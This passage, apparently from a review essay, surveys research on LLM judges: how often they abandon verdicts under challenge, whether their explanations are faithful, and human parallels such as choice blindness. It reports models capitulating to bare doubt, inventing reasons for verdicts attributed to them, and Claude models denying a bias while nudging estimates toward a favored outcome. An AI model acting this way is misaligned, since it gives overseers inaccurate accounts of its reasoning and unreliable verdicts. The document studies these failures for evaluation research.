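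| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | 5.3% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 6.1% | 21% |
| GPT-5.2 | No | 6.4% | 30% |
| Grok-4.1 | No | 3.1% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 3.7% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No | 1.1% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 2.1% | 49% |
| GPT-5 | No | 4.6% | 58% |

Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent judge when judgments were repeated, but it changed about half its verdicts when challenged. An operator therefore can't use a repetition test to predict how a judge will respond when challenged.

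The three judges with a reasoning stage changed their verdicts least often when challenged. Two of them come from Google, so something else about Google's models may explain the result. The two versions of Grok-4.1 are a closer comparison, and the reasoning version changed its verdict about half as often as the other. Working through the text again may give a judge reasons to weigh against the challenge, though *Jagged Judges* wasn't designed to test this.

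The best predictor of whether a verdict would flip was disagreement among the nine judges before any challenge. The larger the majority for a verdict, the less often judges gave it up, with an average rank correlation of −0.59. Each judge's own consistency predicted flips less well, with correlations of magnitude 0.42 when the judgment was repeated and 0.37 when the two arguments swapped places. Disagreement among judges probably means that an item is hard, whereas a single judge can be consistently wrong.

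Judges also changed their verdicts more often on items where human annotators disagreed. On one set of safety questions with two labels, judges who received the message from several reviewers flipped 37% of their verdicts where annotators had split and 27% where they had been unanimous. Ambiguity therefore explains some of the flips, but judges also flipped often on items that people found clear.

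The researchers chose borderline items for most of the datasets, which raised the flip rates. When they repeated one of the safety tasks with a random sample, the message from several reviewers flipped 16% of verdicts instead of 29%, and mild doubt flipped 20% instead of 28%. The persuader flipped 70% on both samples. *Jagged Judges* has no human baseline, so it can't show whether people would hold out better under the same pressure.

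### Challenges for and against the first verdict

Even the mildest challenge in *Jagged Judges* expresses doubt, but *Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) also included a neutral request to reconsider. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, each compared 100 pairs of answers, for a total of 200 verdicts. Exact repetition changed 2 verdicts, and the neutral request changed none. The judges ran at temperature zero, so the lack of changes after the neutral request doesn't show that they reconsidered anything.

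Dutta and Moharir then challenged the verdicts by expressing doubt, reporting that experts disagreed, or presenting an argument. In one design, the challenge always favored the answer the judge had rejected. The judges changed 49% of their verdicts overall and 74% when the challenge cited experts.

In the other design, the researchers chose which answer the challenge would favor without regard to the judge's verdict. About half the challenges therefore favored the answer the judge had already picked, and only 19% of verdicts changed. This design tests whether a challenger can steer the judge towards a particular answer, whereas opposing every verdict tests whether a challenger can overturn it.

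In the second design, the judges gave up about 18% of the verdicts that the challenge opposed and 21% of those that it supported. These rates follow from the overall results. The share of verdicts matching the answer that the challenge favored fell from 51.3% after the neutral request to 49.4% after the challenge, while 19.4% of verdicts changed, so about 9% must have moved towards that answer and almost 11% away from it. The direction of these changes doesn't fit the explanation that the judges gave up 49% of their verdicts when the challenge opposed them and none when it agreed, even though that would have changed about 24% of verdicts, which is fairly close to the actual total.

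A judge may have abandoned a verdict after a message supporting it because the messages that expressed doubt or cited experts first questioned the original verdict, whichever answer they then supported. If the judge took that questioning as a sign of error, it would switch to the other answer, since there were only two. If so, the judge was responding more to being challenged than to the argument in the message.

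The judges gave up 49% of the verdicts that the challenge opposed in the first design, but the corresponding figure in the second was only about 18%. The way the researchers chose the favored answer can't explain this difference, so the two runs probably differed in some other way, such as the wording of the challenges. The 49% is best treated as the result of one stress test, not as the usual rate at which these judges give way.

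In another test, Dutta and Moharir applied all three challenges in sequence. After the expression of doubt, 10% of verdicts differed from the original. The figure rose to 39% after the appeal to experts and fell to 19% after the argument. Some verdicts therefore changed and then returned to the original, although the answers being compared stayed the same.

### The cost in accuracy

Human preferences were available for 86 of the 100 pairs. In the design that opposed every verdict, the judges agreed with the human preference 68% of the time before the challenge. They then gave up 45% of their right verdicts and corrected 54% of their wrong ones. In the earlier formula for accuracy, k is therefore 0.55 and c is 0.54:

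Acc2 = 0.68 × 0.55 + 0.32 × 0.54 = 0.547.

Accuracy falls from 68% to about 55%. Out of 1,000 verdicts, 306 change from right to wrong and 173 from wrong to right. Harmful flips therefore make up 64% of the 479 changes, the same share that Dutta and Moharir report.

After the challenge, judges were right 55% of the time if their first verdict had been right and 54% of the time if it had been wrong, so on average the final verdict hardly depended on the first. Independent reassessment would have done better, since a fresh verdict from these judges was right about 68% of the time. The challenge lowered their accuracy to nearly chance. By the break-even formula, challenges with these effects would help only a judge whose accuracy was below 0.54 / (0.45 + 0.54), or about 55%.

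In *Jagged Judges*, 56% to 63% of flips under scripted challenges were corrupting (from a correct verdict to a wrong one), as were 70% of flips under the persuader. Corrective flips were a statistically significant majority in only 3 of the 60 combinations of dataset, scale and challenge. Accuracy therefore generally fell, but the share of corrupting flips doesn't measure how well the judges told good challenges from bad ones.

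That depends on the judges' accuracy before the challenge. If a judge flips right and wrong verdicts at the same rate, the share of its flips that go from right to wrong equals its starting accuracy. If that share is 60%, a judge that started at 75% accuracy gives up wrong verdicts twice as readily as right ones, while a judge that started at 50% gives up right verdicts one and a half times as readily as wrong ones. Dutta and Moharir's judges started at 68% accuracy and had a share of 64%, so they gave up wrong verdicts only slightly more readily than right ones.

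### When a good judge would flip

A judge that never changed its verdict would score perfectly in all these experiments but could not correct a wrong verdict on appeal. Dutta and Moharir accept that revision can be legitimate, and Laban and colleagues warn against training models to be stubborn. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) therefore tests models on a set in which half the examples call for giving up a wrong answer and half involve pressure to give up a right one.

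In the swimming pool example, a challenger might point out that summary A omits the condition about a buyer. The judge can check the article, see that the objection is correct, and switch to B. If the challenger only expresses doubt, the judge has nothing new to check. Under Bayes' rule, the judge should switch only if the challenge, including the fact that someone made it, is strong enough evidence to outweigh its confidence in A. *BASIL* (2025) similarly treats a user's stated belief as evidence and measures how far a model's response departs from Bayes' rule.

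A judge that followed this rule would give up its doubtful verdicts more readily than its firm ones. Yao and colleagues found that when an objection named an alternative, most of their chatbots gave up firmly held answers almost as often as loosely held ones. The judging studies are somewhat more encouraging. Dutta and Moharir's judges flipped less often on clearer cases, 43% of the time on pairs where the two judges had initially agreed and 75% where they had disagreed. But 43% is a high rate for verdicts that both judges had reached separately.

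An argument should also have the same force whether it is presented as a user's reply or as one of two answers to compare. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested this using worked answers from models that disagreed on multiple-choice questions. They showed a model the opposing answer either as a user's follow-up or side by side with its own answer.

| GPT-4.1's response to the opposing answer | As a user's follow-up | Side by side |
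|---|---|---|
| Gave up a right answer | 23.5% | 13.4% |
| Accepted the correction to a wrong answer | 49.0% | 39.7% |

The follow-up made GPT-4.1 more likely to change its answer in both cases. In this experiment, about half the original answers were wrong, and each wrong answer was challenged with a correct one, so both formats improved accuracy by about 13 points. Most judges start out more accurate. With the same rates and a starting accuracy of 75%, the follow-up would lower accuracy by about 5 points, and the side-by-side comparison would leave it almost unchanged. Seven of the eight models, all but GPT-4o mini, were easier to persuade with the follow-up.

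The style of the challenge had a surprisingly large effect. A casual statement of what the answer should be, with no reasons, persuaded the eight models 84.5% of the time on average, compared with 56.1% for a formal request to assess the opposing answer's full reasoning. Both this gap and the exaggerated response to an adviser's disagreement in the hidden-answer experiment are hard to explain if models are weighing evidence.

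Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that we should assess a model on the support it had for a change at the time, not on whether the new answer turned out to be right. A judge may reasonably accept a strong but misleading argument, so some of the corrupting flips under the adaptive persuader may not be failures of judgment. By the same standard, a judge that corrects a mistake after a bare expression of doubt may just have been lucky. The clearest evidence of capitulation in *Jagged Judges* is therefore the 14% of two-label verdicts that flipped after one mild challenge, although some of those changes may have been ordinary inconsistency.

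Shapira and colleagues also show why it is hard to stop a model from capitulating without making it stubborn. They measured how often models gave up their own answer for a contradictory one suggested by either the user or a source described as trustworthy. The suggested answer was right in half the cases. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 78% of the users' suggestions and 98% of the trustworthy sources', while Claude Opus 5 accepted 21% and 27%. Opus looks far less sycophantic, but it also rejected most of the suggestions from trustworthy sources. Models told not to defer to the user became less willing to accept the trustworthy sources' suggestions too.

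Letting models reason at greater length may ease this trade-off. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) challenged small open models' answers to multiple-choice questions and limited the length of their replies. With at most 96 tokens, Qwen3 4B abandoned 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy fell slightly. With 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% and corrected 43.2%, and its accuracy rose from 66.0% to 71.7%. The break-even accuracy, the initial accuracy below which a challenge helps overall, rose from 59% to 76%.

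Lee concludes that short replies mainly hide a model's ability to correct itself. But the models gave their first answers without reasoning, so the gain may have come from the added reasoning, as it may have in GPT-3.5's reviews of its common-sense answers. A judge that reasons before its first verdict would probably gain less from a challenge.

Dutta and Moharir propose requiring a judge to identify a substantive error before it changes a verdict. This would rule out changes made only because someone disagreed, and it would give the operator a specific claim to check against the text. But a judge that has already decided to give way could find or invent an error to justify the change, much as their judges wrote new explanations that had little in common with the old ones. The requirement would prevent capitulation only if the judge had to find the error before giving way.

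## Whether the stated reasons produce the verdict

A judge can change or keep its verdict for good or bad reasons, so counting how often verdicts change can't show whether the judge is rationalizing. In the swimming pool example, the judge's explanation could read the same whether or not it was rationalizing.

Checking the explanation against the article doesn't settle the question either. Summary B does include the condition about a buyer, but that may not be what caused the verdict. Researchers call an explanation faithful to the extent that it reflects what caused the verdict, so a rationalization can be accurate but unfaithful. Testing faithfulness requires an experiment. The experimenter can change something irrelevant and see whether the verdict changes without the explanation mentioning it, or change the reasoning and see whether the verdict changes accordingly.

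### How people explain their judgments

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passersby to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

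Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explaining a judgment usually don't observe what caused it but infer a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would. In one of their studies, 152 students read a scene from a novel in which a baby drowns. Leaving out a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to the emotional impact that readers reported. Yet 86% of those who read the description said it had increased the impact, and students who hadn't read it predicted much the same effect. If the readers had observed what caused their reactions, their reports should have been more accurate than the guesses of students who hadn't read the description.

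In an unpublished anchoring study that they describe, sixty students estimated how people would behave in three experiments, and some of the students first learned how one participant had behaved. This information strongly influenced some estimates and had no effect on others, but the students reported relying on it to the same moderate degree for all of them. An operator who asks an AI judge whether an earlier score influenced its verdict may get an equally uninformative answer.

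Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that people in these studies may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that other influences on their choices may have mattered more than the one under study. The researchers also picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptics about introspection have tested whether people know the causes of a decision process, when they should have tested whether people can describe the process itself. A shopper might accurately describe comparing the stockings without knowing why they chose the last pair. The objection makes little difference to the operator of an AI judge, who reads explanations to learn what caused the verdict.

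### Defending a choice one did not make

An experimenter can also ask people to explain a choice they never made. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 46 of 354 trials (13%), and in no more than 26% when swaps they reported later were included. The researchers named this effect choice blindness. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) reports a later experiment with jam and tea, in which people noticed no more than a third of the swaps.

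Some of the explanations could not have been the reason for the original choice. A person who had picked a blond woman might cite dark hair, which only the woman in the substituted photograph had. Other explanations fitted only the original photograph, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman mentioned her smile. Independent raters found the explanations of swapped choices as detailed, emotional and confident as those of real choices. A confident, specific explanation is therefore poor evidence that the stated reasons produced the choice. People's explanations of their real choices may still be true, but a listener can't tell from their tone.

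Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the experiment by having people choose the better of two AI responses, a task that AI judges often take over. Each of 50 online workers compared 20 pairs. After four of these choices, the next page labeled the rejected response as the participant's choice and asked for a justification. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 never objected.

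Not all of the other 91% were inventing reasons, though. Only 42 of the 200 justifications (21%) drew on the substituted response. Another 69 (34.5%) described the response that the participant had originally chosen, which was no longer on the screen, so these people apparently remembered something about their choice. A further 71 (35.5%) were too vague to match to either response. Nine participants who never objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards, so not objecting doesn't prove that a participant missed it. Online workers also have little to gain from telling the people paying them that their website has made a mistake.

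Wu then tried a similar deception on 15 language models acting as judges. After each model chose between two responses, the next message calmly told the model that it had preferred the other one and asked what made that response stronger. When the model's reasons for its real choice were still in the conversation, nine models accepted the false attribution at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. When the first reply contained only the letter of the chosen response, four models accepted the false attribution significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models caught almost every false attribution with or without the reasons.

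In this experiment, the letter a model gave is still in the transcript, so the model isn't blind to its choice in the way a person can be. It may notice the discrepancy and go along with the user anyway. In one trial, DeepSeek-V3 first preferred response B because it moved the conversation towards practical steps, and criticized A as vague. After the false attribution, it praised A for being specific and criticized B for going off on a tangent. The texts were the same, so the new reasons must have come from the verdict Wu had attributed to the model. The original reasons may still have been faithful, but the trial shows that this judge could argue fluently for either verdict.

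### Changing the labels and keeping the texts

Telling a judge that it chose the other answer contradicts the transcript, which may itself affect the reply. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) used a subtler change. They had five small open models compare two summaries of the same document and varied only the labels stating each summary's source. In most tests, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other. Two people checked 100 of the pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

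The judges saw the pairs without labels, and then with summary 1 labelled as the work of a language model and summary 2 as the work of older summarizing software. The researchers also swapped these labels, and in another version replaced them with placebo badges that looked credible but carried no information. A judge passes the test, which Tapwal and colleagues call cue invariance, if

P(verdict | texts, labels) = P(verdict | texts)

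and if the measurable properties of its explanations also stay the same on average. Passing doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful, since a judge could ignore the labels and still misreport how it weighed the texts. But a judge that fails has let something irrelevant affect its verdict or its explanation.

The researchers compared three protocols. In the plain one, the judge gives a verdict and a short explanation. The structured one tells it to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. The evidence-first protocol, which the paper calls "Proof-Before-Preference", divides the work into steps:

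1. The judge writes a note on each summary for each of the four criteria, quoting the exact words that support the note. It may not state a preference.
2. The notes are now locked, so the judge can't edit them or add evidence. Using only the notes, it scores each summary from 0 to 5 on every criterion.
3. The judge adds up the scores, with equal weights, to get the verdict. Its justification may refer only to the locked notes.

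The order matters because the judge writes its notes before stating a preference, so it can't fit them to a preference already written down. It also can't soften an inconvenient note after seeing the scores. In the swimming pool example, a note that summary A omits the buyer would still count against A even if the judge later favored A's style.

The table averages the results over the five judges, each of which made about 1,000 comparisons in every condition.

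| Protocol | Ties, no labels | Chose summary 1, no labels | Chose summary 1, labelled as a language model's | Chose summary 1, labels swapped | Chose summary 1, placebo badges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0% | 51% | 92% | 86% | 76% |
| Structured | 76% | 14% | 79% | 78% | 58% |
| Evidence-first | 89% | 5% | 6% | 6% | 6% |

The labels strongly affected the verdicts of the plain and structured judges but hardly affected those of the evidence-first judges. The reason is less clear. If the judges favored summaries labeled as written by language models, swapping the labels should have shifted their choices to summary 2, but they kept choosing summary 1. Either something other than the labels' meaning changed the verdicts, or the swap didn't work as described. A separate breakdown in the paper gives different figures for the swapped labels, so that condition is a weak basis for any conclusion.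 The safer finding is that irrelevant text next to the summaries changed many verdicts.

Tapwal and colleagues also tested a kind of reflection in which the judge saw the swapped labels and then learned the correct ones. The plain judges changed 81% of their verdicts, the structured judges 80%, and the evidence-first judges 14%. If the plain judges started from the verdicts in the table, they ended on summary 1 at most a third of the time, yet they chose it 92% of the time when they saw the correct labels from the start. The correction itself therefore seems to have triggered many of the changes, as a bare objection can.

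### Do the explanations follow the labels?

A change of verdict with unchanged texts shows that the labels mattered, but it doesn't show what happened to the explanations. To measure that separately, Tapwal and colleagues looked at pairs on which a judge gave the same verdict with and without labels. They converted each explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated how far apart the two explanations were:

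distance = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2.

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so the distance runs from 0 to 1. The paper reports an average distance between 0.75 and 0.81, which it interprets as substantial rewriting.

The distance of 0.78 is hard to believe because it corresponds to a cosine similarity of −0.56, and the vectors for two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries are unlikely to point in nearly opposite directions. The number may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than a set amount, which the paper also defines. Even a reliable distance would show only that the wording had changed, which almost any edit to a prompt can cause.

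A more specific measure is whether an explanation is closer in meaning to a description of the label the prompt favored or to a description of the other label. About 43% of Mistral 7B's explanations were closer to the favored label's description, as were 25% to 35% of Llama 3.1 8B's and at most 10% of those from the other three judges. Even an explanation unrelated to the labels would be closer to one of the two descriptions, so these percentages can't show that the labels shaped the reasoning without the same measurement on explanations written with no labels in view.

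The tests of writing style give better evidence. The researchers padded one summary with redundant text and counted the explanations that echoed the change, for example by treating length as detail. These made up 30% to 55% of the plain judges' explanations, 48% to 70% of the structured judges' and 15% to 26% of the evidence-first judges'. The structured judges' verdicts also moved furthest towards the padded summary, by 9 to 14 percentage points. A judge can evidently use a criterion such as completeness to justify a preference for length, so a list of criteria may make rationalization easier.

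The evidence-first judges did well partly because they usually declared a tie. A tie is normally the right answer on these pairs, but a judge that always answered "tie" would pass every test of label influence without reading anything, so an operator would also need to know how often an evidence-first judge recognizes the better of two unequal summaries. Even with the lock, the labels can affect which passages the judge quotes, because the prompt shows them while it writes its notes. Removing the labels from the prompt is simpler and safer where the operator knows in advance what might mislead the judge.

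### New reasons after a flip

Dutta and Moharir looked for rationalization in judges that had changed their verdicts under challenge. The average overlap between a judge's original and revised explanations was 0.23, and it was below 0.20 in 37% of cases. In their second design, the challenge favored an answer chosen without regard to the verdict. The average overlap was almost the same (0.232) across 116 changed verdicts. They conclude that the judges were rationalizing rather than correcting errors.

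But a real correction would also produce new reasons. Suppose the judge in the swimming pool example first writes, "Summary A is clear and covers the main decision." It then rereads the article, finds its mistake, and writes, "Summary A omits the condition about a buyer and summary B includes it." The two sentences contain 16 different words and share four of them ("summary", "a", "and" and "the"). By this simple measure their overlap is 4/16, or 0.25, about the same as in the experiment, even though this judge did what the operator wanted.

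High overlap wouldn't rule out rationalization either. A judge could praise an answer for its brevity and, after a challenge, criticize it for the same brevity. The two explanations would use similar words, but the judge's reversal on whether brevity is a merit would be more suspicious than a new topic.

The figure of 0.23 needs a baseline. Fresh calls to the same judge sometimes reach opposite verdicts on the same pair, and the overlap between their explanations would show how much the wording differs when nobody challenges the judge. If flips under pressure produced about the same overlap, we could not learn anything about the pressure from this measure. Comparing corrective with corrupting flips would also help, since a judge that had found real errors should describe them more specifically when the new verdict is right.

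Dutta and Moharir's other evidence points more clearly to yielding. The judges' stated confidence fell in 81% of reversals in the first design, by an average of 4.9 points. A judge that had just found a decisive error would have little reason to become less sure, although lower confidence is also reasonable when two answers are close. Checking whether the revised explanation correctly identifies a flaw in the original would be more informative. Naming a flaw isn't enough, since Guey and Bougault's models named one in 97% of the cases where they rejected a valid correction to their own draft.

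### Causes that the reasons leave out

In the standard test of faithfulness in language models, the experimenter asks a question twice, once as it stands and once with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that an expert favors it. If the hint changes the answer and the explanation never mentions the hint, the explanation has left out a cause. According to Tapwal and colleagues' summary of *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025), even advanced reasoning models seldom mentioned hints that had clearly influenced them.

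This test can show that an explanation is incomplete, but the reasons the model gave may also have influenced the verdict. If the model ignores the hint, the test provides no evidence either way. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) notes that recent models often ignore hints, and looks instead for influences that come from a model's own preferences.

In one of their experiments, two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, had to judge which of four answers to each question in a file was best. Claude Haiku 4.5 had written all the answers, but the file attributed them at random to two stronger and two weaker models. An unbiased judge would have chosen each label 25% of the time. Both agents favored answers attributed to the stronger models, and there were signs that they also favored those attributed to their own developer's models. On mathematical proofs, Claude Code picked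 the answer labeled Claude Opus 3 37% of the time and the one labeled GPT-4o 26% of the time.

The researchers checked what the agents told the user in 1,000 runs and found no mention of a possible bias or of using the labels. They did not examine the agents' private reasoning in this experiment, so an agent may have considered the labels there without reporting it. Telling the agents to load only the columns needed for a fair assessment removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex, while telling them to load only the questions and answers removed it in both.

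Another experiment, by Betley and colleagues, shows how a series of plausible reasons can hide a bias. They asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and told them that the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. They set the threshold at the median of the model's usual estimates, so an unbiased model's estimates would fall on the good-cause side half the time. Estimates from Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell on that side about 90% of the time.

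In one run, an estimate below 40 million giraffe spots would lead to the good donation. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and revised its estimate to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while insisting that it was ignoring the threshold. Most revisions assumed fewer spots per giraffe, and each number was plausible, but the model biased the result by stopping only once the estimate fell below 40 million. A judge that reconsiders only the verdicts it dislikes could likewise give a defensible reason at every step and still reach a biased result.

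No single run proves that the model's denial was false, because half of the unbiased estimates would also land on the good side. Betley and colleagues therefore work out how many runs must have been biased:

biased share = (share on the good side − usual share) / (1 − usual share).

If 90 of 100 estimates are on the good side and 50 normally would be, the biased share is 0.4/0.5, or 80% of the runs. Suppose that in 35 of the 90 favorable runs the reasoning admits the bias, mentions that one is possible, or doesn't discuss it. Even if all 35 were biased, the other 45 biased runs must have denied it. This method gives a minimum count of false denials, and the researchers still found them in a large share of the Claude models' biased runs. Qwen3.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often admitted that they were aiming for the good donation. The method can't establish whether a model that denies its bias is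 unaware of it or is being dishonest.

An explanation can also be biased by selection even when every statement in it is true. In one scenario, a user asked Claude Fable 5 for research on whether to leave an interesting job for a better-paid one. The model cited a paper on making dull jobs more meaningful in 50% of its replies when the new job was at Anthropic, its developer, but in 15% when the current job was. An evidence-first judge could select accurate quotations in the same biased way, and locking them would preserve the bias.

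Fixing the rules beforehand limits one form of rationalization. Betley and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to choose at random between pairs of leisure activities. When the model had access to a clock, it often assigned digits to activities after seeing the time, and the correlation between its preferences and its choices was 0.53. With a coin-flipping tool, which leaves less room to invent a rule, the correlation fell to 0.14. Likewise, a judge that must fix its criteria before reading the summaries can't decide afterwards that brevity matters more than accuracy.

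*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports that models are less likely to acknowledge a bias in an answer they have already given than to predict one in a future answer. An operator may therefore learn more by describing the label or earlier score to the judge in advance and asking how it would affect the verdict. That prediction still needs checking against real verdicts, since Nisbett and Wilson's readers also predicted wrongly.

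### Altering the reasoning

An experimenter can also edit a judge's reasoning and check whether the verdict changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier study that did this to Claude models by cutting their reasoning short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it. If the verdict stays the same without the second half of the reasoning, the judge didn't need that half to reach it. If an inserted mistake changes the verdict, the judge was using that part of the text. If a paraphrase with the same meaning changes the verdict, the judge was responding to something other than the meaning of its reasons.

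For the swimming pool summaries, the experimenter could replace "A omits the condition about a buyer" with "A includes the condition about a buyer" and let the judge continue. A switch from B to A would show that this statement affects the verdict. If the verdict stays B, the result is ambiguous. Other reasons may have determined the verdict, or the judge may have rechecked the summary and corrected for the false statement without writing that it did so. There may also have been two reasons for B, each sufficient by itself, so that removing either one made no difference.

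*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) applies this approach to single steps and calls a step "decorative" if the answer doesn't depend on it. Even a step that looks like a moment of insight can be decorative. The researchers also found a pattern of internal activity that affects whether a model uses a step. Strengthening the pattern on a step containing an error could make a model that had been ignoring the error follow it to a wrong answer. Weakening the pattern could make a model disregard an error that had misled it.

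These tests work only on reasoning that comes before a verdict. During reflection, the first explanation comes before the second verdict, so an operator could test its effect by keeping the first verdict in the prompt and replacing the explanation with a weaker or irrelevant one. If the judge upheld its verdict just as often, the original reasons weren't causing it to do so.

### Decisions that come before the reasoning

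Even reasoning written before a verdict may only justify a decision the network has already made. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, looked for such early decisions in reasoning models that had to choose whether to call an external tool, such as a search engine. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activity, to predict the choice. The probe predicted it with high confidence before the model began its answer, and in some cases before the model had written any reasoning.

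Successful prediction doesn't prove that the model had already decided. A question about today's weather obviously calls for a tool, so the probe may have detected the kind of question rather than a decision. Esakkiraja and colleagues therefore also tried steering, which here meant shifting the model's internal activity in the direction associated with calling a tool or with not calling one. This reversed the choice in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark. The activity that the probe reads must therefore influence the choice somewhat, but at the low end of that range most choices stayed the same.

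When steering did reverse the choice, the model often justified the new decision in its written reasoning instead of resisting it. This resembles the card trick with the photographs, since the experimenters caused the decision and the model gave reasons that didn't mention their intervention. As with the photographs, the result shows that a model can rationalize a decision imposed on it, but not how often it rationalizes its ordinary decisions.

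*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) had less success with steering. In the one reasoning model it tested, probes could sometimes predict the final answer early, but steering rarely changed that answer. The steering method may have been too weak, or the model's later reasoning may have been able to override its early leaning.

The same paper argues that reasoning after an early decision can be sensible. A confident model gains little from working everything out again, and if it makes a mistake while doing so, returning to its first answer may be better than following the mistake to a wrong conclusion. An early leaning is therefore a problem in a judge only if the judge would have kept its verdict whatever it found in the texts.

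These experiments concern tool calls and question answering, but the same methods could test an evidence-first judge. An experimenter could use a probe to check whether the judge already favors one summary before it writes its first note. The experimenter could then replace a note that favors that summary with one that favors the other, and see whether the final verdict matches the new note or the early preference.

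## Considering the opposite, in people and in models

People and models that lean towards an answer can usually find reasons for it. One remedy is to ask for reasons on the other side, which psychologists call considering the opposite. In people, this has reduced overconfidence, anchoring and the effect of one-sided explanations, sometimes when asking them to be fair did much less. An operator can put the same instruction in an AI judge's prompt, but the judge may take it as a hint that its verdict was wrong. People may take it as a hint too, and only some of the human experiments guard against this.

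### Asking people for the other side

*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) compared the instruction in its title with an instruction to be fair. People assessed new evidence on a social issue in one experiment and tested an impression of someone's personality in another. According to a blog post by Roberto (2017), the fairness instruction told people to be "as objective and unbiased as possible" and to weigh the evidence like a judge or juror. The instruction to consider the opposite told them to ask themselves whether they would have rated a study the same way if its results had pointed in the opposite direction.

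In both experiments, considering the opposite corrected the bias more than the appeal did. The appeal made it more obvious what the experimenters wanted, so a wish to please them can't easily explain the difference. Lord and colleagues also got some people to consider the opposite without telling them to, by using materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable.

*Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) tested which kind of reason affects people's confidence in their answers. People chose between two answers to general-knowledge questions and stated how likely they were to be right. In the first experiment, they wrote every reason they could find for and against both answers before choosing. In the second, they chose an answer, wrote one or two reasons, and then stated their confidence. Everyone also answered a set of questions without writing reasons.

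The table shows overconfidence, which is average confidence minus the share of right answers, and calibration error, which is the average squared gap between stated confidence and accuracy. A perfectly calibrated person has a calibration error of 0.

| Reasons written | People | Overconfidence without reasons | Overconfidence with reasons | Calibration error without and with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
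| All reasons for and against both answers | 68 | 9.1 points | 2.8 points | 0.022, 0.005 |
| One reason for the chosen answer | 66 | 9.8 points | 9.4 points | 0.020, 0.018 |
| One reason against the chosen answer | 55 | 7.4 points | 5.2 points | 0.015, 0.009 |
| One of each | 68 | 6.7 points | 5.7 points | 0.012, 0.006 |

The second row is the most useful control. Writing a supporting reason takes about as much work as writing a contrary one, but it changed almost nothing, so the extra effort can't explain why contrary reasons helped. Koriat and colleagues suggest that people already think of supporting reasons when they assess their confidence.

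Calibration improved significantly only in the first and third rows. The researchers were puzzled that the last row showed no significant effect, but the calibration error there fell by 0.006, as much as in the third row. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that adding a supporting reason cancels the benefit of a contrary one. The researchers did notice that contrary reasons written next to a supporting one often merely qualified it.

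People also found it hard to argue against themselves. The researchers excluded 11 of the 66 people assigned to write contrary reasons because they had written mostly supporting ones. The method also failed in *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), where lawyers who listed reasons they might not achieve their goals in a case were no better calibrated about their chances than other lawyers.

### The value of an old car

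People answering general-knowledge questions have to rely on memory, while an AI judge has the texts in front of it. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tested people who could also examine what they were judging. An experimenter took a ten-year-old car to 60 mechanics and dealers, supposedly to find out whether a dent was worth repairing. He told some that he thought the car should sell for 2,800 German marks and others that it should sell for 5,000, asked whether that was too high or too low, and then asked for their own estimate. With half of the experts, he first mentioned that a friend thought the 2,800 figure was too low or the 5,000 figure too high, and asked what argued against the figure.

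| Before estimating | Average estimate after hearing 2,800 | Average estimate after hearing 5,000 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 2,520 | 3,563 | 1,043 |
| Reasons against the suggested figure | 2,783 | 3,130 | 347 |

Raising the suggested figure by 2,200 marks raised the estimates by 1,043, a slope of 0.47. When people gave reasons against the figure, the slope was 0.16. Mussweiler and colleagues explain this by selective recall, which Strack and Mussweiler had proposed earlier. In their account, a high figure brings to mind facts that suit a valuable car, and arguing against it also brings to mind the rust and the mileage.

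However, the friend's opinion was also information. An expert who gave it some weight would have moved in the same direction without recalling anything new. The researchers considered a similar explanation, that experts had been too polite to contradict a customer until the question made it acceptable. They point out that experts who gave more arguments against the high figure also gave lower estimates, which this explanation alone wouldn't predict. But the correlation was only −0.39 among 15 people, not significant by the usual two-sided test, and there was no such relationship for the low figure.

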